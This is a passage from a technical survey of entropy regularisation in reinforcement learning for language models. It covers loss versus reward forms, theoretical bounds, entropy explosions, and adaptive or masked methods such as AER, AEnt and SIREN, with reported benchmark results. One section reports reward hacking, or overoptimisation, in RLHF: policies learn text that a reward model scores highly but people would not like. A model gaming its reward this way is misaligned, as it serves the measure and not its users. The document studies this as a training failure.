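Developers can add the bonus in two places. In the loss form, they compute the entropy at every position of the sampled responses and add it to the objective. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models*, write it as an average over the response:

$$J=J_{\text{RL}}+\alpha\,\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}h_t$$

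The sampled text counts as given, so the gradient of the bonus only widens the next-token distributions at positions the policy has already reached. In the reward form, entropy is part of the return, and a token also gets credit for the uncertainty that comes after it. The gradient of the total entropy shows the difference:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t h_t\Big]=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\nabla_\theta h_t\Big]+\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\sum_{s>t}h_s\Big]$$

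The loss form has only the first expectation. Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017) point out in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning* that its gradient is therefore not the proper gradient of reward plus total entropy.

Suppose a response has two tokens. First token A can be followed by only one token, and first token B by any of eight, all equally likely. With no reward, the loss form gives A and B equal probability, because that maximises the entropy of the first choice. The reward form gives B a probability of 8/9, which makes all nine responses equally likely. Sequence entropy is 1.73 nats under the loss form and 2.20 under the reward form.

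Schulman and colleagues compared the reward and loss forms of the entropy bonus on Atari games, using a coefficient of 0.01 and three random seeds. The reward form did as well or possibly better, even though they had tuned the other settings for the loss form.

A simple way to implement the reward form is to add $-\alpha\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ to the reward of each sampled response, since the average of $-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the sequence entropy. This needs only the probabilities of the sampled tokens. Computing the loss form exactly requires the full distribution at every position, and *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists memory use among the loss form's drawbacks. One 8,000-token response from a Qwen2.5 model involves about 1.2 billion logits.

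The reward form can also favour long answers, because entropy is never negative and every extra token adds some. At an average token entropy of 0.1 and $\alpha=0.001$, a response of 1,000 tokens earns a bonus of 0.1, and one of 10,000 tokens earns 1, as much as a correct answer. Schulman and colleagues saw a related effect in Q-learning, a method that learns the value of each action. They compared an entropy bonus with a KL penalty towards the uniform policy. The two differ only by a constant at each step, but the bonus did slightly better than the standard method and the penalty did worse. They suspected that the constant was responsible, since it rewards longer episodes.

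At a single position, the loss form has a simple effect. The previous section gave the average change in a token's logit from the reward as $\eta\,p_vA_v$. Adding the gradient of the bonus gives

$$\Delta z_v=\eta\,p_v\big[A_v+\alpha(-\log p_v-h)\big]$$

The bonus works like an extra advantage, positive for tokens rarer than $e^{-h}$ and negative for more likely ones.

This formula shows why one coefficient rarely suits a whole run. As the model masters a problem, the reward has less effect on the update, but the bonus has about as much as before. In the earlier example, the token probabilities were 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the first two tokens led to correct answers. The first token has an advantage of 0.1, and a coefficient of 0.001 reduces it by 0.0004. Later, when the wrong token's probability has fallen to 0.001 and the other two have kept their ratio, the first token's advantage is 0.001.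 The same coefficient now reduces it by 0.0003, and a coefficient of 0.005 reduces it by 0.0014, which reverses the update.

### The policy that a bonus aims at

The formula for the ideal policy under a KL penalty extends easily to a bonus on sequence entropy. For one prompt, the objective is now

$$\sum_y\pi(y)R(y)-\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}-\alpha\sum_y\pi(y)\log\pi(y)$$

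The same steps as before, with one extra term, give

$$R(y)-\beta\Big(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}+1\Big)-\alpha\big(\log\pi(y)+1\big)+\lambda=0$$

Collecting the terms in $\log\pi(y)$ and exponentiating yields

$$\pi^*(y)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta}}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R(y)}{\alpha+\beta}\right)$$

The bonus weakens the effect of the reward because $\alpha+\beta$ replaces $\beta$ in the exponential. It also raises the reference probabilities to a power below 1, which flattens them. The table applies the formula to the three answers from the first section, with reference probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

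| $\beta$ | $\alpha$ | Correct A | Correct B | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 65.7% | 32.8% | 1.5% |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 56.7% | 40.1% | 3.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 53.8% | 38.1% | 8.1% |

In the second row $\alpha+\beta$ is still 0.5, so the reward has the same weight as in the first row and the whole change comes from flattening. The odds of A over B drop from 2 to 1.4, which gives the variety a developer wants, but the flattening also doubles the wrong answer's share.

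The flattening is more dangerous with a real vocabulary, because the reference probabilities contain what the model learned about language before reinforcement learning. Suppose one sensible token has almost all the probability at some position, and 150,000 nonsense tokens have $10^{-10}$ each, a total of 0.0015%. If $\alpha$ is a ninth of $\beta$, the power is 0.9 and the nonsense tokens' total share grows to 0.015%. If $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, the power is 0.5 and their share grows to 60%.

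The reward can compensate for this flattening at one position. At $\alpha=\beta=0.04$, it multiplies the weight of a correct response relative to a failed one by $e^{12.5}$, or about 270,000. But the reward applies this factor only once per response, while the flattening acts at every token. Over 1,000 such positions, the responses that contain nonsense outweigh the sensible one by a factor of $2.5^{1000}$, or about $e^{916}$.

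Without a KL penalty, as in many recent RLVR recipes, the formula reduces to $\pi^*(y)\propto\exp(R(y)/\alpha)$, which doesn't depend on the reference model. Under this distribution, a failed proof is as likely as any string of random tokens that earns the same reward. In practice, the policy still starts from the pretrained model, and training may stop long before the policy gets close to this distribution.

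### What Shen's bounds prove

*On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (Shen, 2025) examines how far a trained policy can be from the best one, with and without an entropy bonus. The analysis assumes that every token in every context has its own logit, as the covariance rule does.

Without a bonus, low entropy implies a small gradient. If $J_R$ is the expected reward,

$$\|\nabla J_R\|\le 2H_{\text{seq}}$$

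At a single position, the gradient for the logit of token $v$ is $p_vA_v$, where $p_v$ is the token's probability and $A_v$ is its advantage. If the total reward lies between 0 and 1, the advantage cannot exceed $1-p_v$ in size, because the average it is measured against includes the token itself with weight $p_v$. Since $1-p_v\le-\log p_v$, the sizes of these gradients add up to at most the entropy at that position. A policy whose entropy has collapsed therefore barely learns any more.

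Whether it has stopped at a good place depends on a further inequality. If the gradient's size is at most $\epsilon$, the shortfall in reward on a prompt is at most

$$\frac{\sqrt{T}\,N}{P}\,\epsilon$$

where $T$ is the maximum length, $N$ is the number of training prompts, and $P$ is the probability of the most likely optimal response. If the policy has almost lost every optimal response, $P$ is tiny and the shortfall can be large. As a numerical guarantee the inequality is weak. For 1,000 tokens, 7,500 prompts and $P=0.01$, the factor in front of $\epsilon$ is about 24 million.

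With a bonus on the total entropy, the bound has two parts:

$$\text{shortfall}\ \le\ \frac{\epsilon^2}{2\alpha C}+\alpha\big(T\log|V|-\log N^*\big)$$

Here $\epsilon$ limits the gradient of the combined objective, $C$ depends on the policy, and $N^*$ is the number of optimal responses. The first part has $\epsilon^2$ in place of $\epsilon$, which helps when $\epsilon$ is small. The second part, the bias, remains even when the gradient is zero. It is $\alpha$ times the difference between the highest entropy any policy can have, $T\log|V|$, and the highest entropy an optimal policy can have, $\log N^*$.

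For $\alpha=0.001$, responses of 1,000 tokens, a vocabulary of 100,000 and one optimal response, the bias is

$$0.001\times 1{,}000\times\log 100{,}000\approx 11.5$$

The total reward is at most 1. More correct answers hardly help: with $10^{100}$ optimal responses the bias would still be 11.3.

An upper bound of 11.5 on a quantity that cannot exceed 1 is uninformative, so the proof gives no guarantee for training with a bonus, though a policy trained that way may still be excellent. The first part of the bound is no more useful for a real model, because $C$ shrinks with the square of the smallest token probability and as the number of possible contexts grows.

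In this example, a policy that always writes the one correct response gets a reward of 1 and no entropy bonus, while a policy that picks every token uniformly at random gets almost no reward but a bonus of 11.5. The random policy therefore scores higher on the objective, although gradient steps from a pretrained model might never lead to it. This result also depends on summing the entropy over tokens. If the developer averages it over the response instead, as Jiang and colleagues do, the random policy's bonus is only 0.0115, and the policy that writes the correct response scores much higher.

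Shen also used a synthetic task to test how the scarcity of optimal actions affects the entropy bonus. The policy made a single choice among 100,000 actions, of which 1, 5, 10 or 15 were optimal and earned a reward of 1. Another 500 earned 0.2, and the rest earned nothing. To imitate pretraining, the optimal actions and 500 random others started with somewhat higher logits. Over 20 runs per setting, with coefficients chosen by grid search, the bonus improved results when there were 10 or 15 optimal actions but not when there were 1 or 5.

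This result fits Shen's claim that a bonus helps less when good answers are scarce, but the bias term can't explain it, because that term is below 0.01 for a single choice with the tested coefficients, 0.0005 and 0.0007. More likely, the optimal actions were hard to find. Each began with a probability of roughly 3 in 100,000, so a batch of 64 samples had less than a 0.2% chance of including it. A bonus that spreads probability over 100,000 actions does little to help find it.

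### From no effect to an explosion

Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on maths problems with the loss form of the bonus and no KL penalty. With a coefficient of 0.001, entropy fell almost as it did without a bonus, and average accuracy over five benchmarks was 44.5%, against 44.2% for the baseline. With a coefficient of 0.005, entropy exploded at step 40.

They then gave the model from step 40 a problem from AIME 2024 and looked at its predictions. Before training, a few meaningful tokens had nearly all the probability for the first position. After the explosion, the distribution was close to uniform over the vocabulary, and meaningless tokens ranked highest. The original model was uncertain at only a few positions, often at words such as "Once" or "Then" that open a step of reasoning, whereas the model from step 40 was uncertain almost everywhere and wrote gibberish.

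The bonus is too small a part of the objective to explain this. Average entropy over a response cannot exceed 11.9 nats, so with a coefficient of 0.005 the bonus is worth at most 0.06, compared with 1 for a correct answer. Jiang and colleagues suggest a chain reaction in which one odd token makes the model less certain about the next. The way GRPO-style training computes advantages probably also contributes, because the reward can discourage bad tokens only after the policy has sampled them, and only in groups where some responses still succeed. Once every response in a group fails, the reward no longer counteracts the bonus.

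A policy can also gain a lot of entropy by moving a little probability to the unused part of the vocabulary. Moving 1% of the probability from a nearly certain token to one plausible alternative adds about 0.06 nats, while spreading that 1% over 150,000 tokens adds about 0.18. In *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that on average fewer than five tokens in the vocabulary of Qwen2.5-7B had a probability above one in a million. In their experiments, a coefficient of 0.05 drove the policy to the uniform distribution.

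Hu and colleagues trace the fragility to the derivative of entropy with respect to a token's probability, $-(1+\log p_v)$, which is largest for the rarest tokens. It becomes very large when summed over the vocabulary and every step of a long response. However, training changes logits, and the gradient with respect to a logit has an extra factor of $p_v$. For a token with probability $10^{-10}$, that gradient is about $2\times10^{-9}$. The gradients for all 150,000 such tokens add up to about 0.0003, whereas the gradient for the most likely token in the three-token example is −0.31. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the actual update also depends on the network and the optimiser. Their calculation shows which tokens could add entropy, but it does not predict how fast training will move probability to them.

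Longer responses make the problem worse. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *TRE*, reason that if a share $\varepsilon$ of the probability leaks to invalid tokens at each step, a response of $T$ tokens contains none of them with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^T$. With a leak of 0.1%, 60% of 512-token responses are free of invalid tokens, compared with only 1.7% of 4,096-token responses. The formula overstates the harm for models that can recover from an invalid token.

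They tested the idea by training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with PPO under different length limits. On the MATH dataset, coefficients of 0.0001 and 0.001 improved accuracy at a limit of 512 tokens, but every coefficient they tried reduced it at limits of 4,096 and above. The pattern was similar on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. A coefficient of 0.0001 helped at 32 tokens but not at 512. A coefficient of 0.01 lowered the score by 30 percentage points at 32 tokens and by 64.1 points at 512, from 64.12% without a bonus to almost zero. A higher limit also gives the model without a bonus more room to improve, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of accumulated errors, but a coefficient chosen on short answers clearly doesn't carry over to long ones.

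Even a coefficient that avoids an entropy explosion may barely improve scores. In three comparisons by Shen on models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, GRPO with a fixed bonus beat plain GRPO by less than one point on average over six maths benchmarks. In the two comparisons that measured training time, the bonus reduced the time needed to reach plain GRPO's best score from 57 to 49 GPU-hours and from 237 to 215.

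A coefficient can also stop working partway through a run. In one of these runs, with a coefficient of 0.002, entropy was steady at first but began to fluctuate strongly after about 175 steps, around the time the test score levelled off. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's report, likewise notes that a coefficient that balances the fall in entropy at one stage can be too weak or too strong a few hundred steps later.

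### A bonus in place of the KL penalty in RLHF

A policy with too much freedom can also learn to produce text that a learned reward model scores highly but people would not like, so the reward rises while quality falls. This is called overoptimisation or reward hacking. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, Çağatan and Akgün (2025) tested whether an entropy bonus could prevent it without a KL penalty. They had reason to hope so because they had derived SimPO, a successful method that trains on a fixed set of preferences without a reference model, from an entropy-regularised objective.

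They trained Pythia models of 1 and 2.8 billion parameters to summarise posts from the TL;DR dataset. The algorithm was RLOO, which, like GRPO, compares each response with others to the same prompt. Let $r_\phi$ be the reward model's score, and let $p_t$ and $q_t$ be the probabilities of the summary's token $t$ under the policy and the reference model. The two versions of the reward were then

$$r_\phi-\beta\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{p_t}{q_t}\qquad\text{and}\qquad r_\phi-\frac{\alpha}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_t$$

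GPT-4o-mini then judged whether each model summary was better than the reference summary. The models won 30–35% of these comparisons before reinforcement learning, and well-behaved runs with a KL penalty reached about 50–55%.

At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, which suits the KL penalty, the 1B model overoptimised with every entropy coefficient. At $10^{-7}$ it did reasonably well, but it also won about half its comparisons when the coefficient was zero, so the improvement came from the lower learning rate. The 2.8B model never beat its starting point with the bonus, even at $5\times10^{-8}$, whereas with the KL penalty it did well at a learning rate 20 times as high.

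Çağatan and Akgün explain the difference between the KL penalty and the entropy bonus by how each treats text that is unlikely under the reference model. If the policy gives a 50-token summary an average log-probability of $\log 0.5$ per token and the reference model gives it $\log 0.001$, the KL penalty deducts about $311\beta$ from the summary's reward. The entropy bonus adds $0.69\alpha$, because it depends only on the policy's own probabilities. Unlike the bonus, the KL penalty therefore lowers the reward for text far from the reference model, where the reward model is least reliable.

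Çağatan and Akgün's measurements are consistent with this account. In the runs with an entropy bonus, the KL divergence from the reference model grew almost linearly, and the steps between successive policies became larger. With a well-tuned KL penalty, the divergence grew only slowly after the initial improvement. The 2.8B model still overoptimised when they reduced its clipping range from 0.2 to as little as 0.0001. But total divergence cannot fully explain the collapse, since the 1B and 2.8B models ended at nearly the same divergence and only the 2.8B model collapsed.

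Entropy rose in the overoptimised runs and declined or stayed stable in the good ones. Çağatan and Akgün conclude that the bonus makes reward hacking worse. The correlation alone does not establish this, because drifting into unfamiliar text may itself raise a policy's entropy. They also tried penalising entropy, which prevented overoptimisation in the 1B model at the learning rate of $10^{-6}$, but in the 2.8B model either stalled learning or failed to stop overoptimisation. None of these experiments combined an entropy bonus with a KL penalty, so they show that the bonus is a poor substitute for the KL penalty but not how the two would work together.

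## Entropy bonuses that adapt or apply to selected tokens

A fixed entropy coefficient can work at one stage of a run and fail at another, so several groups have changed how they apply the bonus. Some raise and lower its strength during training, some restrict it to certain tokens, and one project strengthens it only after a run has stalled.

### A coefficient that follows a target entropy

The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes how the developers of Skywork-OR1, a family of open maths and coding models, first tried fixed entropy-bonus coefficients. With a coefficient of 0.0001, the entropy of their 7-billion-parameter maths model fell towards zero, while 0.0005 and every larger value they tried led to an entropy explosion. At 0.001, entropy fell steadily on one set of maths problems and rose steadily on another. They therefore made the coefficient depend on the measured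 entropy.

Let $e_k$ be the token entropy at training step $k$, $e^*$ the target, and $c_k$ a stored coefficient that starts at zero. The coefficient that actually multiplies the bonus is $\alpha_k$:

$$\alpha_k=\begin{cases}c_k & \text{if } e_k\le e^*\\ 0 & \text{if } e_k>e^*\end{cases}\qquad c_{k+1}=\begin{cases}c_k+\Delta & \text{if } e_k<e^*\\ c_k-\Delta & \text{if } e_k>e^*\end{cases}$$

The team used a target of 0.2 and a step size $\Delta$ of 0.005. With invented entropy readings, five steps go as follows.

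| Step $k$ | Entropy $e_k$ | Stored $c_k$ | Coefficient used $\alpha_k$ | Next $c_{k+1}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.18 | 0 | 0 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.015 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.015 | 0 | 0.010 |
| 4 | 0.19 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.015 |

The steps are so large that a single low entropy reading raises the stored coefficient to 0.005, a value that caused an explosion when the team kept it fixed. This works because the bonus switches off as soon as entropy passes the target, as at step 3.

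The formula sets no lower limit on $c_k$. If entropy stays above the target for the first ten steps, $c_k$ falls to −0.05. When entropy then drops below the target, the negative coefficient turns the bonus into a penalty that pushes entropy down further. A floor at zero prevents this. The team's code presumably has such a floor, because entropy in the 7B model mostly stayed above 0.2 throughout training.

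The team tested the controller in a setting with four optimiser steps per batch, where entropy collapsed quickly and scores stalled without it. The controller prevented the collapse and improved the scores, but entropy remained unstable. The team suspects that the bonus raised the probabilities of many unintended tokens, because it covers the whole vocabulary. Delay may also contribute, because the controller measures entropy once per batch and uses the same coefficient for all four steps.

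They recommend the controller only for one or two optimiser steps per batch, where it is most stable. But a run with one step needs it least, because entropy declined slowly even without any bonus. That baseline scored 69.2% on AIME 2024 and 53.3% on AIME 2025, close to the final 7B model. In the four-step setting, raising the upper clipping limit to 1.25 or 1.265 also prevented collapse, although DAPO's value of 1.28 made entropy rise sharply.

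### A relative target and a bonus for hard questions

An entropy target of 0.2 doesn't suit every model. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy Regularization*, found that starting entropy varies widely with the base model, training data and sampling temperature. Their method, Adaptive Entropy Regularization (AER), sets the target to a fraction $\tau$ (0.4 by default) of the entropy at the first training step. With that default, a run that starts at an entropy of 0.5 gets a target of 0.2, and one that starts at 1.0 gets 0.4.

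They also found that the best coefficient depends on difficulty. When they trained Qwen3-4B-Base on hard competition problems, a larger fixed coefficient improved accuracy. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, it reduced accuracy. A coefficient of 0.1 caused a sudden drop on both. AER therefore combines an overall coefficient $\alpha_t$ with a weight for each question $x$:

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\max\big(0,\ \alpha_t+\Delta\,\text{sgn}(H^*-H_t)\big),\qquad \alpha_t(x)=\alpha_t\,\frac{\max(0,\ g^*-g(x))}{g^*}$$

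Here $H_t$ is the current entropy, $H^*$ is the target, and $g(x)$ is the share of correct responses in the question's group. The defaults are $\Delta=0.005$ and $g^*=0.2$. With eight responses per question, a question with no correct responses has the full coefficient, one with a single correct response has 37.5% of it, and one with two or more has a coefficient of zero.

When all eight responses to a question fail, only the bonus contributes a gradient for that question, because Zhang and colleagues use no KL penalty. In their tests on Qwen3-8B-Base, setting $g^*$ to zero, which limits the bonus to these questions, gave the best average accuracy, 55.8%. Rewards on other questions still constrain the policy through shared parameters, but a batch of mostly unsolvable problems would leave little to counteract the bonus.

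The overall coefficient also has no upper limit and, unlike Skywork's, doesn't switch off when entropy passes the target. After 20 steps below the target, $\alpha_t$ is 0.1, and it takes 20 steps above the target to return to zero. The bonus stays active during those steps, so entropy could overshoot. Entropy didn't overshoot in the runs that Zhang and colleagues show. It stayed at a moderate level, and responses were shorter than the baseline's.

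The scores below are averages over four maths benchmarks. Clip-Higher is DAPO's raised clipping limit, and Clip-Cov removes the gradient of a few high-covariance tokens.

| Method | 4B, accuracy | 4B, pass@32 | 8B, accuracy | 8B, pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 43.9 | 64.0 | 46.0 | 66.0 |
| Clip-Higher | 45.3 | 63.9 | 51.3 | 74.5 |
| Clip-Cov | 50.1 | 70.6 | 55.0 | 75.2 |
| AER | 51.1 | 72.5 | 55.4 | 76.0 |

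AER's lead over GRPO is large, but its accuracy is only 1.0 and 0.4 points higher than Clip-Cov's. Zhang and colleagues also chose each method's checkpoint by its accuracy on AIME 2025, one of the four benchmarks.

On the 8B model, a tuned fixed coefficient averaged 48.8%, difficulty weighting alone 53.7%, and the adaptive target alone 53.5%. The adaptive-target run may not isolate the effect of the target, because its four scores are the same as those of a run with $g^*=1$, where the formula still gives harder questions a larger bonus.

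Average accuracy stayed between 53.1% and 55.4% for every $\tau$ from 0.2 to 1.2, so the exact target mattered little. This makes the method easier to reuse, but it weakens the claim that entropy is best kept well below its starting level. The defaults also worked without retuning on another set of maths problems, with both Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. On the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B, AER scored 33.0% on AIME 2024, against 25.7% for GRPO. On Llama-3.1-8B, it raised MATH500 accuracy only from 13.3% to 16.1%.

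In an outside comparison, *PAEC* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller benefit from AER. Its implementation on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 32.4% accuracy over five benchmarks, compared with 30.3% for GRPO. The model was older and smaller than those in the original experiments, so this doesn't contradict the original results, but a gain of two points is a safer expectation for a new setting than a gain of nine.

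Tying the target to the starting entropy can set it too low. If a run begins with an entropy of 0.05, perhaps because of a low sampling temperature, the target is 0.02, and the controller allows nearly the same collapse it should prevent.

### Leaving out improbable tokens

The controllers above adjust how strongly the bonus acts, but they still compute entropy over the entire vocabulary. AEnt, the method that Shen proposes after his analysis of the plain bonus, uses a *clamped entropy* instead. At each position it keeps a set $V_t$ of the most probable tokens, rescales their probabilities to sum to one, and takes the entropy of the result:

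$$\tilde h_t=-\sum_{v\in V_t}\tilde\pi_t(v)\log\tilde\pi_t(v),\qquad \tilde\pi_t(v)=\frac{\pi_t(v)}{\sum_{u\in V_t}\pi_t(u)}$$

Tokens outside the set get no gradient from the bonus. The set is large because it is chosen by number of tokens rather than by their total probability. In one of Shen's two main settings, AEnt excludes the least probable 33% of the vocabulary, which leaves about 102,000 tokens in a Qwen2.5 model. This lowers the maximum entropy per token only from 11.9 to 11.5 nats and would shrink the bias term in Shen's bound by about 3%.

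AEnt also adjusts its coefficient $\alpha$, but only when the clamped entropy $\tilde H$ leaves a chosen band:

$$\alpha\leftarrow\text{clip}\Big(\alpha+r\max(0,\tilde H_{\text{low}}-\tilde H)-r\max(0,\tilde H-\tilde H_{\text{high}}),\ \alpha_{\min},\ \alpha_{\max}\Big)$$

The coefficient changes more the further entropy is outside the band. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Shen used a band from 0.15 to 0.24 and a rate $r$ of 0.002. With these settings, a clamped entropy of 0.10 raises the coefficient by 0.0001, a fiftieth of a Skywork step. The coefficient started at 0.002 and was limited to between 0.0006 and 0.009, which limits the effect of a faulty entropy measurement.

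Averaged over six maths benchmarks, the results were as follows.

| Model | GRPO | With plain bonus | With AEnt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 45.0 | 45.2 | 46.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-distilled Qwen 1.5B | 61.6 | 62.5 | 64.4 |

Shen picked the checkpoint with the highest average test score for each method, so all of these numbers are somewhat inflated. AEnt used 7–9% more computation per update than GRPO but reached GRPO's best score in fewer GPU-hours (35 instead of 57 for the first model, and 186 instead of 237 for the second).

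A separate test compared the adaptive coefficient with a constant one, using the clamped entropy in both cases. Scores were similar, but with the constant coefficient entropy rose sharply partway through training and responses filled with repeated reasoning. Adapting the coefficient therefore seems to help mainly with stability and response length. Any gain in accuracy over the plain bonus would have to come from the clamping, but such a gain is hard to explain when so much of the vocabulary remains after clamping. Still, AEnt beat the baselines at every clamping share Shen tried.

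Using AEnt in a new setting requires choosing the clamping share, two entropy limits, two coefficient limits, a starting coefficient, a rate, and when adjustment begins. Shen's choices differed considerably between his two models. For the distilled model, he moved the entropy limits to 0.35 and 0.62 and cut the starting coefficient to 0.0003.

### SIREN's two masks and its anchor

Jiang and colleagues restrict the bonus much more tightly in SIREN (Selective Entropy Regularization). Their *top-p mask* keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$, rescales those probabilities to sum to 1, and computes the entropy from them. In the three-token example with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, an illustrative $p$ of 0.8 keeps the first two tokens. Their rescaled probabilities are 0.78 and 0.22, which lowers the entropy from 0.80 to 0.53 nats. If one token alone reaches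 the threshold, the entropy at that position is zero.

A *peak-entropy mask* then selects the positions in each response where this recomputed entropy, $h'_t$, is highest. These are often words such as "Consider" or "Answer", along with mathematical terms. With $m_t=1$ at the selected positions and 0 elsewhere, SIREN averages over all positions in the batch and penalises the squared distance from the average's starting value $\bar H_0$:

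$$\bar H=\frac{\sum_t m_t h'_t}{\sum_t m_t},\qquad J=J_{\text{RL}}-\alpha\,(\bar H-\bar H_0)^2$$

The gradient of the added term is $2\alpha(\bar H_0-\bar H)\nabla\bar H$, so the term acts as an entropy bonus whose coefficient grows as entropy falls further below its starting value. For $\alpha=0.005$, a starting entropy of 1.0 and a current entropy of 0.6, the effective coefficient is 0.004. The coefficient is zero at the starting value and negative above it, where the term pulls entropy back down. The correction takes effect at every optimiser step, whereas a separate controller adjusts only once per batch.

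Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 46,000 maths problems with Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that omits division by the standard deviation and by response length. They used a raised clipping limit and 16 updates per batch, and evaluated the model on five maths benchmarks. For majority-vote accuracy, a question counts as solved if the most frequent answer among 8 or 32 samples is correct.

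| Method | Average accuracy | Majority-vote accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 21.3 | 39.9 |
| Dr. GRPO, no bonus | 44.2 | 48.7 |
| Plain bonus, coefficient 0.001 | 44.5 | 49.2 |
| Entropy term added to the advantage | 43.5 | 46.4 |
| Updates only on high-entropy tokens | 43.3 | 49.8 |
| Clip-Cov | 43.0 | 48.2 |
| KL-Cov | 44.5 | 49.5 |
| SIREN | 46.1 | 54.6 |

SIREN beats the plain bonus by 1.6 points in average accuracy but by 5.4 in majority vote. The majority-vote gain may be larger because SIREN's wrong answers are more scattered. If a model is right 40% of the time, its majority vote is wrong when it gives one particular wrong answer 45% of the time, but right when its errors are spread over many different answers.

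The majority-vote lead also depends on few questions. Across the two AIME sets, SIREN solved 21 of 60 questions by majority vote and the plain bonus solved 16. That five-question difference accounts for 3.3 points of the 5.4-point lead. Jiang and colleagues validated on the full test sets of all five benchmarks every ten steps and reported the best checkpoint, which favours methods whose scores fluctuate.

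Removing parts of SIREN had uneven effects.

| Version | Average accuracy | Majority-vote accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full SIREN | 46.1 | 54.6 |
| Without the top-p mask | 43.1 | 49.2 |
| Without the peak-entropy mask | 44.0 | 48.9 |
| Squared distance only, no masks | 43.6 | 52.3 |
| Both masks, ordinary bonus | 30.6 | 44.3 |

With both masks but an ordinary bonus, entropy rose far too high even at a coefficient of 0.0001, so spreading probability over nonsense tokens can't fully explain entropy explosions. As the distribution flattens, a top-p set needs more tokens to reach its threshold, and the bonus covers more of the vocabulary. The squared distance prevented this. It also beat both single-mask versions in majority vote, which suggests either an interaction between the masks or noise between runs.

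SIREN still needs a suitable coefficient. A value of 0.001 hardly affected entropy, while 0.005 worked, although a plain bonus with that coefficient made entropy explode. The gains were smaller on other models: average accuracy was 37.0% on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, compared with 36.3% for Dr. GRPO, and 8.7% on Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 7.3%. Jiang and colleagues tested no model above 8 billion parameters and no task outside maths. Because of the top-p mask, the bonus also cannot help a good continuation that has already become too improbable to enter the set.

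### Softer masks and weighted advantages

Yang and colleagues argue that a hard mask discards useful entropy gradients at the positions it excludes. Their method, PAEC (Position-Aware Entropy Calibration), instead gives each position a smoothly varying weight, which is higher when the distribution is uncertain and the two most probable tokens have similar probabilities. It adds an ordinary bonus on the weighted entropy and a squared penalty when that entropy falls below a set fraction of its level early in training.

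On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, PAEC reached 41.6% in majority vote, 2.9 points above AER, but its average accuracy was only 0.3 points higher. Removing the penalty for low entropy reduced majority vote to 38.8%, and removing the weights reduced it to 38.3%. Yang and colleagues selected checkpoints on AIME 2023, which was not among their test benchmarks. Unlike SIREN's squared distance, PAEC's penalty does nothing when entropy is too high. PAEC also keeps its ordinary bonus on, so it has no safeguard against an entropy explosion.

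Training can also use an entropy target to adjust the advantages directly. Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue in *STARE* that entropy terms can cause oscillations and remain sensitive to their settings. When the batch's entropy is below the target, their method multiplies the advantages of the least probable sampled tokens in successful responses by a factor above one. An optional version also weakens the penalty on such tokens in failed responses. When entropy is above the target, training returns to ordinary GRPO.

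This does not push the policy towards tokens it never sampled. In tests on models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, entropy stayed near its target, with 7B runs lasting over 5,000 steps, and accuracy on AIME 2024 and 2025 was 4–8 points above DAPO and other baselines. The method cannot help with questions on which every response fails, because multiplying an advantage of zero changes nothing, whereas AER's bonus is strongest on those questions. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) describes a related method that rescales the updates that raise entropy and those that lower it, according to how much each contributes.

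### Going back after a stall

A target-based controller reacts to low entropy even if the model is still improving. *Long-MDR* (Tai, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) intervenes only when entropy has dropped and the reward has stopped rising. The paper trains a 9-billion-parameter agent to answer research questions by searching the web and examining images, in up to 75 rounds of tool use.

Their trigger compares moving averages of entropy, $\bar H_u$, and of the answer score, $\bar a_u$, with their values $w$ updates earlier:

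$$\bar H_{u-w}-\bar H_u\ge\delta_H\qquad\text{and}\qquad|\bar a_u-\bar a_{u-w}|\le\delta_a$$

If both conditions hold for several checks in a row, training restores the model and optimiser state from a checkpoint before the drop. It then resumes with the entropy coefficient raised to 0.005 and the learning rate lowered from $2\times10^{-6}$ to $1.5\times10^{-6}$. Tai and colleagues don't use a strong bonus from the start because the early policy already explores a lot, and more pressure to explore could interfere with learning from its first successes.

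In the main run, they went back to step 20 and trained to step 25. Entropy eventually recovered, the KL divergence from the reference model grew more slowly, and validation accuracy was higher than in the original continuation. This is weak evidence for the bonus itself, because the learning rate changed at the same time and the comparison covers one intervention and only five steps.

The limit on tool use also complicates the comparison. The resumed model scored 42.3% on BrowseComp-V³, a benchmark of visual web research, with a limit of 75 rounds, but 35.7% in the final evaluation, where the limit was 50. Some of the improvement in validation may therefore come from the higher limit.

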